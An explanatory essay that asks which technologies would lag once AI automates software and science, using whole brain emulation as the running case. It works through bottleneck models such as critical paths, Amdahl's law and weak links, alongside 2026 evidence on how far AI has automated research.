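# Which Technologies Would Arrive Late Once Software and Science Are Automated

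## What the question asks and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work of software engineers and scientists. Some technologies would then arrive far sooner than they otherwise would have, and others only a little sooner, because part of the work behind them is physical and slow. The usual example is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Even if AI could write any program and plan any experiment, and the software for an uploaded mind were ready, nobody could upload a mind without an image of a whole brain fine enough to show how its cells connect. The world has too few microscopes that can make such an image, and building more and running them would take time.

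Whether microscopes would be the last missing piece is open to dispute, but the example raises three questions that apply well beyond brains. Which technologies would lag? Can anyone identify them before the AI exists? And would work done today make them arrive sooner, or would the AI of a few years from now quickly redo that work?

Few people have tried to answer these questions for particular technologies. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, complained in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but very little about how hard any given technology is to develop, even though some of them predict near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of automated research. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that starts from explicit assumptions about AI and works out how fast a specific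 technology would follow.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It predicts the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This gives us a general reason to expect uneven progress and a rough idea of where to look for late technologies, but not which of them anyone would end up waiting for.

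### Stages of automation

"Automated software and science" can mean several things, and the outcome of the microscope example depends on which meaning is used. It helps to think of AI as taking over work in four stages.

In the first stage, coding, AI writes and repairs programs while people decide what the programs are for. In the second stage, AI does research that can be carried out entirely on computers. It proposes, runs and interprets computational experiments, such as training a model or simulating a protein. In the third stage, AI directs laboratory work. It decides which samples to prepare and which measurements to take, interprets the results and orders the next round, but human technicians still do the physical work, using instruments from human-run factories. In the last stage, AI runs the laboratories and factories itself, through robots, and can build more instruments and robots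 without waiting for people.

Different fields will reach these stages at different times. Robotic chemistry laboratories could be routine before anyone has automated brain dissection. The stages are useful mainly because they mark changes in what limits research. As long as the experiments are computations, more computers mean more research. Once AI has to direct a laboratory, research is limited by the supply of benches, instruments and trained technicians. An AI at that stage could design an excellent microscope and still have to wait for an ordinary supplier to make a thousand of them. If AI also runs the factory, the number of microscopes can grow much faster, and the remaining delays are those that no amount of equipment can shorten, such as the time living cells take to mature.

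### How far automation has come

By late 2026 AI companies were well into automating coding and partway into automating research done on computers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that as Claude produced more code, human review of that code became the constraint. This is a small example of a late technology, because speeding up one step left people waiting for the next.

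For research on computers, the most direct evidence comes from the companies. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and do a good deal of steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

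Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, rated the company's AI research tasks on a scale from 0, where AI contributes nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research. At level 4, which Epoch AI labels "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated, at level 3 or above, on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

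Both companies are evaluating their own work. Anthropic has conceded that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% is also a share of work, not a gain in speed, so research could be only slightly faster if the remaining 74% takes as long as before.

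In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check on the speed of AI development at Anthropic, after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders also cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found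 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR found that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast. Part of this gap may be exaggeration, since the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and part may be timing, since the newest model had little chance to affect a year's worth of progress. But we would also expect such a gap if AI sped up many tasks and left some necessary ones nearly as slow as before. It is hard to tell from outside which explanation matters most.

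Independent work suggests that people still have to do some steps of open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in AI as Normal Technology, presents case studies that support the claim in its title. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly summarised METR's findings as showing that AI is speeding up the company's research but cannot yet make, on its own, the most important contributions to training a model.

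Scientific work outside AI is harder to judge. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of how well AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. The previous version scored 24.7%, according to R&D World. The jump is large, but it rests on the company's own account, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of how much sooner a laboratory would finish a project.

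None of these figures measures AI at a laboratory bench. Of the six headings in Epoch AI's list of research tasks (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), only "run" involves physical equipment, and that equipment is computer clusters. A company could reach level 5 on every task and be no closer to making a microscope, unless its AI then designed something that helped.

### Whole brain emulation

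Mind uploading is technically called whole brain emulation. It means scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original would. The standard account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists three requirements. The first is scanning, which means preserving the brain, usually cutting it into manageable pieces, and imaging all of it at a resolution that shows the smallest parts that matter. The second is interpreting the scan, which means tracing the cells and their connections, identifying the cell types, and supplying rules for how each type responds to signals and changes over time. The third is a computer with enough memory and processing power to run the model, along with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

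In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that an emulator needs a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next, but not a theory of how the whole brain produces thought. The larger behaviour should then emerge without anyone having explained it. They add that some understanding of function is unavoidable, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the model. If they are right, uploading is a good test case because it depends more on gathering an enormous amount of data from one physical brain than on a major theoretical discovery, which many AI scientists working together might make quickly.

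### Late, difficult and gating

People often confuse three properties of a technology. It is late if it arrives after the other things a project needs. It is difficult if working it out takes a lot of ingenuity and effort. It gates a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it or a substitute.

The easier part of a project can be the part that finishes last, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose human scientists would take forty years to learn to interpret a brain scan and ten years to build and run enough microscopes. If the two efforts start together and neither needs the other's results, uploading arrives in year forty, when interpretation is finished. Now suppose AI cuts interpretation to two years and the microscope work to six. Uploading then arrives in year six, and the microscope work finishes last even though it is the easier problem and takes less time than before.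 Ranking technologies by how hard they look to today's scientists could therefore be a poor guide to the order in which they arrive, because abundant AI researchers may save the most time on the puzzles that look hardest.

Gating depends on the goal as well as the technology. Sufficiently powerful computers gate uploading even if they arrive twenty years before anything else does. An interstellar probe may be among the last technologies to arrive, but it doesn't gate a cure for dementia. The exact wording of the goal can matter too. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of normal human behaviour from one that reproduces a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. A fine scan of a woman's brain gates the goal of preserving her memories. If the goal is only to have a humanlike mind running on a computer, a scan of somebody else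 would do, and possibly an AI system built without any scan. The number of people to be uploaded also matters, because a fleet of microscopes that is adequate for one volunteer could be far too small for a million.

There is little point in trying to hurry a technology unless it would otherwise arrive late and something people care about depends on it. Difficulty alone is a weak reason to hurry it, and is sometimes a reason to leave the problem for the AI.

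### Assumptions about AI

The question assumes that AI keeps improving. METR found no significant obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but that finding covers only one company and a short period. People could also choose to slow progress. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its own agents, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A delay of a year or two would shift the dates but might not change the order of technologies much. A long stall would change the question, because human researchers would keep doing most of the work and the difficult technologies would again tend to arrive late.

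The answer also depends on how capable the AI is, which the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) does not settle. AGI commonly means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts, a definition that does not include physical work. Two forecasters can both assume AGI and disagree completely about when new microscopes would arrive, because one of them has also assumed robot factories. Epoch AI's remedy is to specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs, and what machinery they control, and then to vary these assumptions to see which conclusions still hold.

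To answer the objection that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own, Epoch AI begins with something easier to picture, a billion AIs that each match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could build a given technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But showing that a shortage of microscopes would hold up expert-level AIs doesn't show that it would hold up more capable ones, which might find a way to image a brain with far fewer microscopes.

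## What makes one technology hold up another

In the strict sense, a bottleneck is the prerequisite that arrives last, so the goal arrives sooner only if that prerequisite does. People often use the word more loosely for anything slow, expensive or in short supply, but such a step holds nothing up if something else takes longer. For example, a shortage of microscopes holds up uploading only if everything else uploading needs is ready first and nobody finds another way to image a brain in the meantime.

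### Prerequisites and routes

When a technology needs all of its prerequisites and people can work on them side by side, it arrives when the last one does. Its arrival date is the maximum of theirs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used this rule when he simulated possible arrival dates for whole brain emulation. If it takes a further time d to put the finished pieces together, the date is

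T = d + max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

where T₁ to Tₙ are the arrival dates of the prerequisites.

The number of prerequisites depends on how finely one divides the work. Sandberg and Bostrom list three for emulation, while Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) count the simulated body and environment as a fourth. But scanning itself requires microscopes, methods for preserving and cutting tissue, and somewhere to store the images. The same formula applies to those, and then to whatever the microscopes need. The bottleneck may be something mundane several levels down, such as a shortage of diamond knives for cutting tissue.

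Many goals can be reached by more than one route. We date each route by its latest prerequisite, and the goal by its earliest route. Suppose one route to a brain scan needs a stain that arrives in year 3 and a microscope that arrives in year 9, while another needs only an implantable probe that arrives in year 7. The scan is possible in year 7. The microscope arrives last, but it isn't a bottleneck, because the probe makes it unnecessary. If engineers finish the microscope three years early, in year 6, the scan arrives only one year sooner, because the probe would have made it possible in year 7 anyway.

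Probes are a real candidate. Eth, Foust and Whale consider tiny probes that could gather data inside a living brain to be one of the two most uncertain factors in the future of emulation. (The other is whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive.)

The two rules also show how a forecast can go wrong. It may be too late if there is a route nobody has thought of, since a new route can only bring the date forward, and too early if there is an unknown prerequisite, which can only push the date back. Very capable AI could change the date either way, by inventing a new route or by discovering that emulation needs a measurement nobody had planned to make.

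### How AI moves the bottleneck

Suppose emulation needs a scan, a way to interpret it, and enough computing power. Suppose also that work on all three starts today and that none of them depends on another.

| Prerequisite | Years without AI | Speed-up from AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 30 | 20 times | 1.5 |
| Scanning | 15 | 3 times | 5 |
| Computing | 10 | 4 times | 2.5 |

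With AI, brain emulation arrives in year 5 instead of year 30, and the bottleneck becomes scanning instead of interpretation. The whole project goes only six times as fast, even though AI makes interpretation twenty times as fast. An AI that interpreted brains a thousand times as fast as people do would not bring emulation any earlier, because scanning would still take until year 5.

AI also changes the value of speeding up scanning development. Halving the time it takes makes no difference without AI, because interpretation still takes 30 years, but with AI it cuts the wait for emulation from 5 years to 2.5. Scanning and computing are then ready at the same time, so speeding up scanning further doesn't help unless computing also arrives sooner. If both were available immediately, emulation would still have to wait 1.5 years for interpretation.

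Binder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a similar shift within the work on brain scans. Software makes mistakes when it traces neurons through a scan, and people have to correct these mistakes slowly by hand. Binder expects that this proofreading will probably stop being a bottleneck after AGI, and that physical scanning will then limit progress.

### Critical path and slack

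The example assumed that the three kinds of work could go on at the same time, which may be roughly right for some of it. Binder treats scanning and functionalization (finding the rules by which neurons respond and change) as largely independent problems. But nobody can apply those rules to the scan until the scan is finished.

If no interpretation could start until scanning was complete, emulation would take 5 years of scanning plus 1.5 years of interpretation, or 6.5 years. This chain is the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the method for finding it in the late 1950s to plan the construction and maintenance of chemical plants.

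Computing takes 2.5 years and isn't on this path, so it has four years of slack, meaning it could finish four years late without delaying emulation. When all three kinds of work ran side by side and emulation took five years, computing had 2.5 years of slack and interpretation had 3.5. If a chip shortage had delayed computing by three years in that version, emulation would have arrived half a year late and computing would have become the bottleneck.

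What is worth speeding up depends heavily on whether steps run in sequence or side by side. Halving the time for interpretation saved nothing when the steps ran side by side, but it saves nine months when they run in sequence, because every step then adds to the total. Brain emulation probably falls somewhere in between. Researchers could learn many of the rules from mouse brains while the human scan was still running, and perhaps leave only six months of interpretation for afterwards. Whether interpretation would hold up emulation therefore depends on how much of it has to wait for the scan, as well as how long it takes.

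### Amdahl's law

The work on a single prerequisite also mixes steps that AI could speed up enormously with steps that it might barely affect. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before, and limits how fast the whole program can run. If a share p of the original time goes k times as fast, then

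speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The same arithmetic applies to research. A ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI doubles the speed of thinking, the project takes six years. If thinking is ten times as fast, it takes 2.8 years, and at a hundred times as fast it takes 2.08. The project can't take less than the two years of waiting, so speeding up thinking beyond tenfold saves less than ten months.

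This could explain why AI would speed up scanning only threefold in the earlier example. If ten of the fifteen years were spent on design and five on building and running microscopes, AI that made design instantaneous would leave the five years shown in the table.

Cutting the waiting becomes more valuable as thinking gets faster. Halving the two years of waiting in the ten-year project always saves one year, which is a tenth of the original project but half of what remains once thinking takes no time.

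This use of Amdahl's law assumes that the waiting time stays fixed. A cleverer researcher might choose a more informative experiment and need one round instead of two, or replace a round with a simulation, which would shorten the two years of waiting too. How much the wait can shrink depends on why each step is slow, which the calculation doesn't show.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much of the work was sped up. Suppose AI let a company's programmers write code three times as fast, but the company released new software only 1.25 times as often. Amdahl's law would then imply that writing code had been 30% of the work of producing a release, and that the other 70%, such as testing, review and deciding what to build, took as long as before. This estimate is rough, because some of the extra code could have gone into projects that nobody meant to release.

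### Weak links

Economists use a more general model, in which doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, more of one task is useless without more of the others, as with left and right shoes.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, illustrate the idea with this formula:

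Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts done of each task. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is less than 1, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. As the amount of a task goes to infinity, its term in the sum goes to zero, so that task stops limiting output but can't make output infinite. If every task but one is infinite, output equals the amount of the remaining task. Economists call such tasks weak links because total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task.

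If each Y on the right is the speed of one step, in completions per year, the rules from earlier in this section are special cases of this formula. As σ approaches zero, the project's speed approaches that of its slowest step, which is the maximum rule for prerequisites that people work on in parallel. At σ = 1/2, the formula amounts to adding up the time each step takes, as in Amdahl's law. With a higher σ, fast steps can compensate more for slow ones, as when good simulations replace some experiments.

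Jones and Tonetti then ask how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 1/2, infinitely productive software development would raise GDP by only about 2%. For cognitive work in general, they assume a share of one third of GDP, half of what the economy pays to labour. The gain is 50% at σ = 1/2, and less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. At σ = 3/4 output more than triples, and at σ = 1 it becomes infinite. Different assumptions about σ could therefore account for most of the disagreement about what cognitive automation could achieve.

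Their case for a low σ rests partly on studies of how easily capital can replace labour. They cite an analysis of many such studies that puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They consider these to be upper limits on σ, because in practice firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect that share to have risen as computing got cheaper.

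This is decent evidence about the US economy as a whole, but weak evidence about any one technology. We can't infer from it how many experiments a microscope developer could skip by thinking harder, and σ could be much higher or lower in microscope development than in the whole economy. The formula for the gain also assumes that nothing else changes. In a real laboratory, researchers who no longer had to analyse data could prepare samples instead, which would speed up the slow step a little.

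When σ is below 1, much of the benefit of automation comes late. Using Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines on 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6, and the remaining 5% of tasks would then limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that can invert matrices extremely fast, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

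History offers some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that people still do by hand soon limit the gains from better machines. The figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the pattern holds for laboratories, then once thinking costs little, automating the next physical step should help more than lowering that cost further.

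Economists and AI researchers draw very different conclusions about growth from this reasoning. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sides with the economists and, drawing on Jones, expects modest effects on growth even if AI keeps improving very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

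Weak links do not rule out very fast growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) emphasised that bottlenecks might constrain growth, but also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Two people could therefore agree on the whole model and still make very different forecasts if one expects capable robots in 2030 and the other in 2060.

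Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even as they slow the benefits, since breaking a single link can do great damage. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in a system whose builders had to get every part working, so the minimum rule often applies for attackers.

### Finding a bottleneck in advance

All of these calculations start from a list of prerequisites, which may be incomplete. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) made this his main criticism of forecasts for whole brain emulation. He argued that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. A slowly developing technology in the neglected part could hold up emulation even if every forecast for the well-studied parts were correct.

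Bottlenecks can also be hard to spot because they affect only part of a prerequisite that otherwise seems to be advancing quickly. In computing, for example, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that processors have improved far faster over the past thirty years than memory or the connections that carry data between chips. It cites a detailed 2020 analysis which found that the speed of moving data to and from memory, and the delays in sending it between processors, limited simulations of neurons. A forecaster who extrapolated processor speeds could therefore badly misjudge when computing will be good enough, even with accurate data.

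A long list of prerequisites also makes it easy to underestimate how long a project will take. Suppose a project needs ten independent prerequisites, each equally likely to take four years or six. The project will finish in four years only if all ten do, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. It will almost certainly take six years, even though the average forecast for each prerequisite is five. Forecasters who leave out half of the prerequisites, or who use only the average date for each, will therefore tend to be too optimistic about the project.

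Alstott's more encouraging claim is that forecasters can predict bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. The worked example shows how this could be true. Suppose each of the three estimates with AI could be off by up to 40% in either direction, with all values in that range equally likely and the errors independent. Scanning would take between 3 and 7 years, computing between 1.5 and 3.5, and interpretation between 0.9 and 2.1. We would have little idea when emulation would arrive, since the longest plausible wait is more than twice the shortest. But scanning would still come last about 98% of the time, so we could identify the bottleneck without knowing the dates precisely.

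The method fails when the estimates are close together. If computing took 4.5 years instead of 2.5, its range would be 2.7 to 6.3 years, almost completely overlapping scanning's. The method also fails when the errors are large and affect one prerequisite much more than the others. This second problem is serious for AI because we know least about the speed-ups. If AI made scanning ten times as fast instead of three, scanning would take 1.5 years and computing would become the bottleneck. An error that large is easy to imagine, since nobody has yet seen AI run a microscope factory. Alstott's claim is therefore most useful where physical facts firmly limit how much a step can speed up.

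Identifying the bottleneck can help forecasters direct research and judge how much warning people will get before emulation. Alstott proposes directing researchers towards the bottleneck technologies, since work on the others would not bring emulation any closer for the time being. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his point that the amount of warning depends on the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling arrive. If scanning came last, outsiders could watch the microscopes being installed and estimate when the scanning would finish. If the last piece were an insight into how neurons behave, a single discovery could complete the project with very little notice.

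### Reverse salients

Historians of technology have a related idea, the reverse salient, which is easy to confuse with a bottleneck. In military language, a reverse salient is a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind the rest. In *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity systems, Thomas Hughes applied the term to a component that lags behind the others as a system grows. One of his examples is early direct-current electricity, which was too expensive to send over long distances. Engineers worked hard on the problem, but the eventual solution was a rival system that used alternating current.

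A reverse salient is a part of a system that performs poorly compared with the rest, whereas a bottleneck is defined by when it arrives. Direct current was a reverse salient. Its weakness limited how far electric lighting could spread, but homes and offices near the power station had light before anyone fixed that weakness.

A component can be a reverse salient or a bottleneck without being both. Slow memory is a reverse salient in computing, and chip designers have good reasons to work on it. But if computing as a whole has 2.5 years of slack, as in the worked example, slow memory does not hold up emulation. Brain scanning could be improving faster than any other part of neuroscience and still be the bottleneck, because it has so much further to go.

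## Which research steps more intelligence does not shorten

Whether AI could shorten a slow step depends on why the step is slow. A cleverer colleague might save a biologist most of the two months she would otherwise spend stuck for an idea, but he couldn't save her two months of waiting for cells to mature unless he knew of an experiment that didn't need the cells.

The argument that physical technologies will lag behind software and theory has four premises:

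1. Developing a physical technology includes steps that need time to pass, equipment, or new data.
2. Better planning and simulation cannot replace those steps.
3. Working in parallel cannot compress them.
4. Nobody, human or AI, can build robots and factories fast enough to make much difference.

A step doesn't have to satisfy all four conditions to cause a delay. Neurons in a dish take months to mature however many factories there are, so building factories faster doesn't help. More microscopes do speed up brain imaging, so that delay depends entirely on how quickly someone can build them. In general, a step stays slow if planning can't replace it and either parallel work doesn't help or the equipment for parallel work takes too long to arrive.

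### Why steps are slow

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate existing laboratory equipment. Amodei thinks intelligence would be worth less where something else is scarce, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five factors that would still limit the AI: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

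Intrinsic complexity and physical laws mostly limit what anyone can achieve, rather than how long it takes. Very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than today's computers can, and waiting wouldn't help. The other three factors can delay a technology in several different ways.

Some steps are slow because living things grow and chemicals react at their own pace. Amodei says that many experiments on cells take days or weeks, while those on animals take months or more and those on people often take years. According to Binder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, chemically preparing a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks, and growing neurons for experiments takes at least several months.

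Equipment can also limit research. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators produce too little relevant data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other data come only from using a technology. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that this limits how fast even AI products can develop. A self-driving car has to fail on real roads before its developers can learn from those failures. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) discusses how developers must wait for these data to accumulate, and how the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

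Laboratory work also takes practised hands. Andrew Carroll (2026) recalls that in the first year of his doctorate he wanted to watch plant cells regrow their walls, and coconut water contains hormones that help them recover. Scientists don't know all of these hormones or how they work, and harsh processing ruins the effect, so he couldn't simply order the ingredient. Instead, he bought a fresh coconut from a supermarket, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water.

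Some tests cannot be repeated on the same sample because they destroy it. Current methods for scanning a brain in enough detail involve slicing it up, and some also swell the tissue in a gel to make small features visible. If the scan misses an important molecule, researchers cannot scan that brain again to find it. Binder's memo therefore predicts that they will practise on at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before they attempt a human one. Even if they could test and improve their method every two months, this practice would add at least several months.

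Finally, research can be held up waiting for permission. Amodei thinks bureaucracy in clinical trials delays progress unnecessarily, and he names nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a broader version of this problem as "asymmetric acceleration". Speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. They compare a tenfold acceleration to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. While a regulator spent a year reviewing an application, technology would then advance as much as it used to in ten years.

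### Ideas as the real constraint

A reasonable objection is that the slow steps in physical research have mattered less than they appear to, because science has mostly been short of good ideas. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, occur about once a year in biology and together account for more than half of its progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

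Amodei's best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of the projects were also small and poorly supported. If he is right, much of the delay in biology that seems to come from slow experiments happened because nobody had yet thought of the right experiment.

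This objection is a good reason to expect faster invention, where we would expect ingenuity to matter most, but a weaker reason to expect large physical projects to finish quickly once the method has been invented. Amodei's own list of breakthroughs includes electron microscopes, which engineers had to build, and genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude over the last couple of decades. Scanning an entire human brain is more like making sequencing cheaper than like noticing what CRISPR could do.

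### Planning and simulation

Even if no one can speed up a three-month experiment, AI might make it unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to get more out of existing data and to replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. Where a real experiment is unavoidable, they think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. They point out that AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which is in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experiments.

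AlphaFold greatly reduced the need for further experiments, but only because it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out and putting into a public archive. In a field without such an archive, somebody has to create one first, and that could easily be the slow step. Researchers also need some real measurements to check whether they can trust a simulation.

Predicting one case from others also works only if the cases are alike. Proteins all fold according to the same physics, but a person's memories probably depend on connections shaped by their own experiences. Neither their genome nor a thousand scans of other brains would reveal all of those connections. Better planning could reduce how closely researchers have to examine the person's brain, but they would still have to examine it.

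It is hard to know in advance how much AI could avoid. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks it would increasingly find ways around them, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks that even this concedes too much, and doubts that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks have no way around them. The doubt is reasonable, but we still lack the methods for getting around them. We can be much more confident that a better AI would find some shortcuts than that it would find one for the particular step that holds up a technology.

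### Working in parallel

An invented example shows what parallel work can and can't do. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds keeps a certain kind of cell alive. Researchers can put any mixture of the compounds into a dish and see after two months whether the cells survived. If they use one dish at a time and test half of the remaining compounds in each, they need ten rounds, or 20 months.

Intelligence helps if it produces a theory that rules out all but 32 compounds, because the search then takes only five rounds, or ten months. Testing more dishes at once helps even more. The researchers could number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, set up ten dishes on the same day, and put a compound in the first dish if its first digit is 1, in the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of surviving dishes would then identify the right compound after a single two-month round,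 without any theory.

Both methods take at least two months. The search could be shorter only if the cells showed their response sooner or researchers could predict it without growing them.

Experiments are harder to run in parallel when each depends on the result of the last. Researchers could prepare for every possible result and run all the follow-up experiments at once. With ten possible results per experiment, this turns a series of three experiments into 111 simultaneous ones, which an automated laboratory might manage. A series of ten would require about 1.1 billion. Sometimes the experiments can't be run simultaneously at all, because a later one needs a physical product of an earlier one. For example, researchers can't study a mouse's grandchildren until its children have bred.

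Amodei grants that some of biology's major discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent and that AI could pursue hundreds at once. That would make biology as a whole advance much faster. It would help less with any one technology that needs a long series of tests, each depending on the one before, such as a scanning method that researchers have to try, examine and correct several times.

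### Robots and factories

Where more equipment would speed up research, the gain depends on how soon the equipment could arrive. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that it could arrive quickly. He defines AGI as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and mainly lacked a system that could see and think well enough to control them. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

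Binder then calculates how fast an economy of such robots could grow, assuming no new science. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction times. It could grow this fast mainly because it could make its own workers and so put far more of its output into growth. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since extra factories would have no workers. If an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, that output would still double every 20 months.

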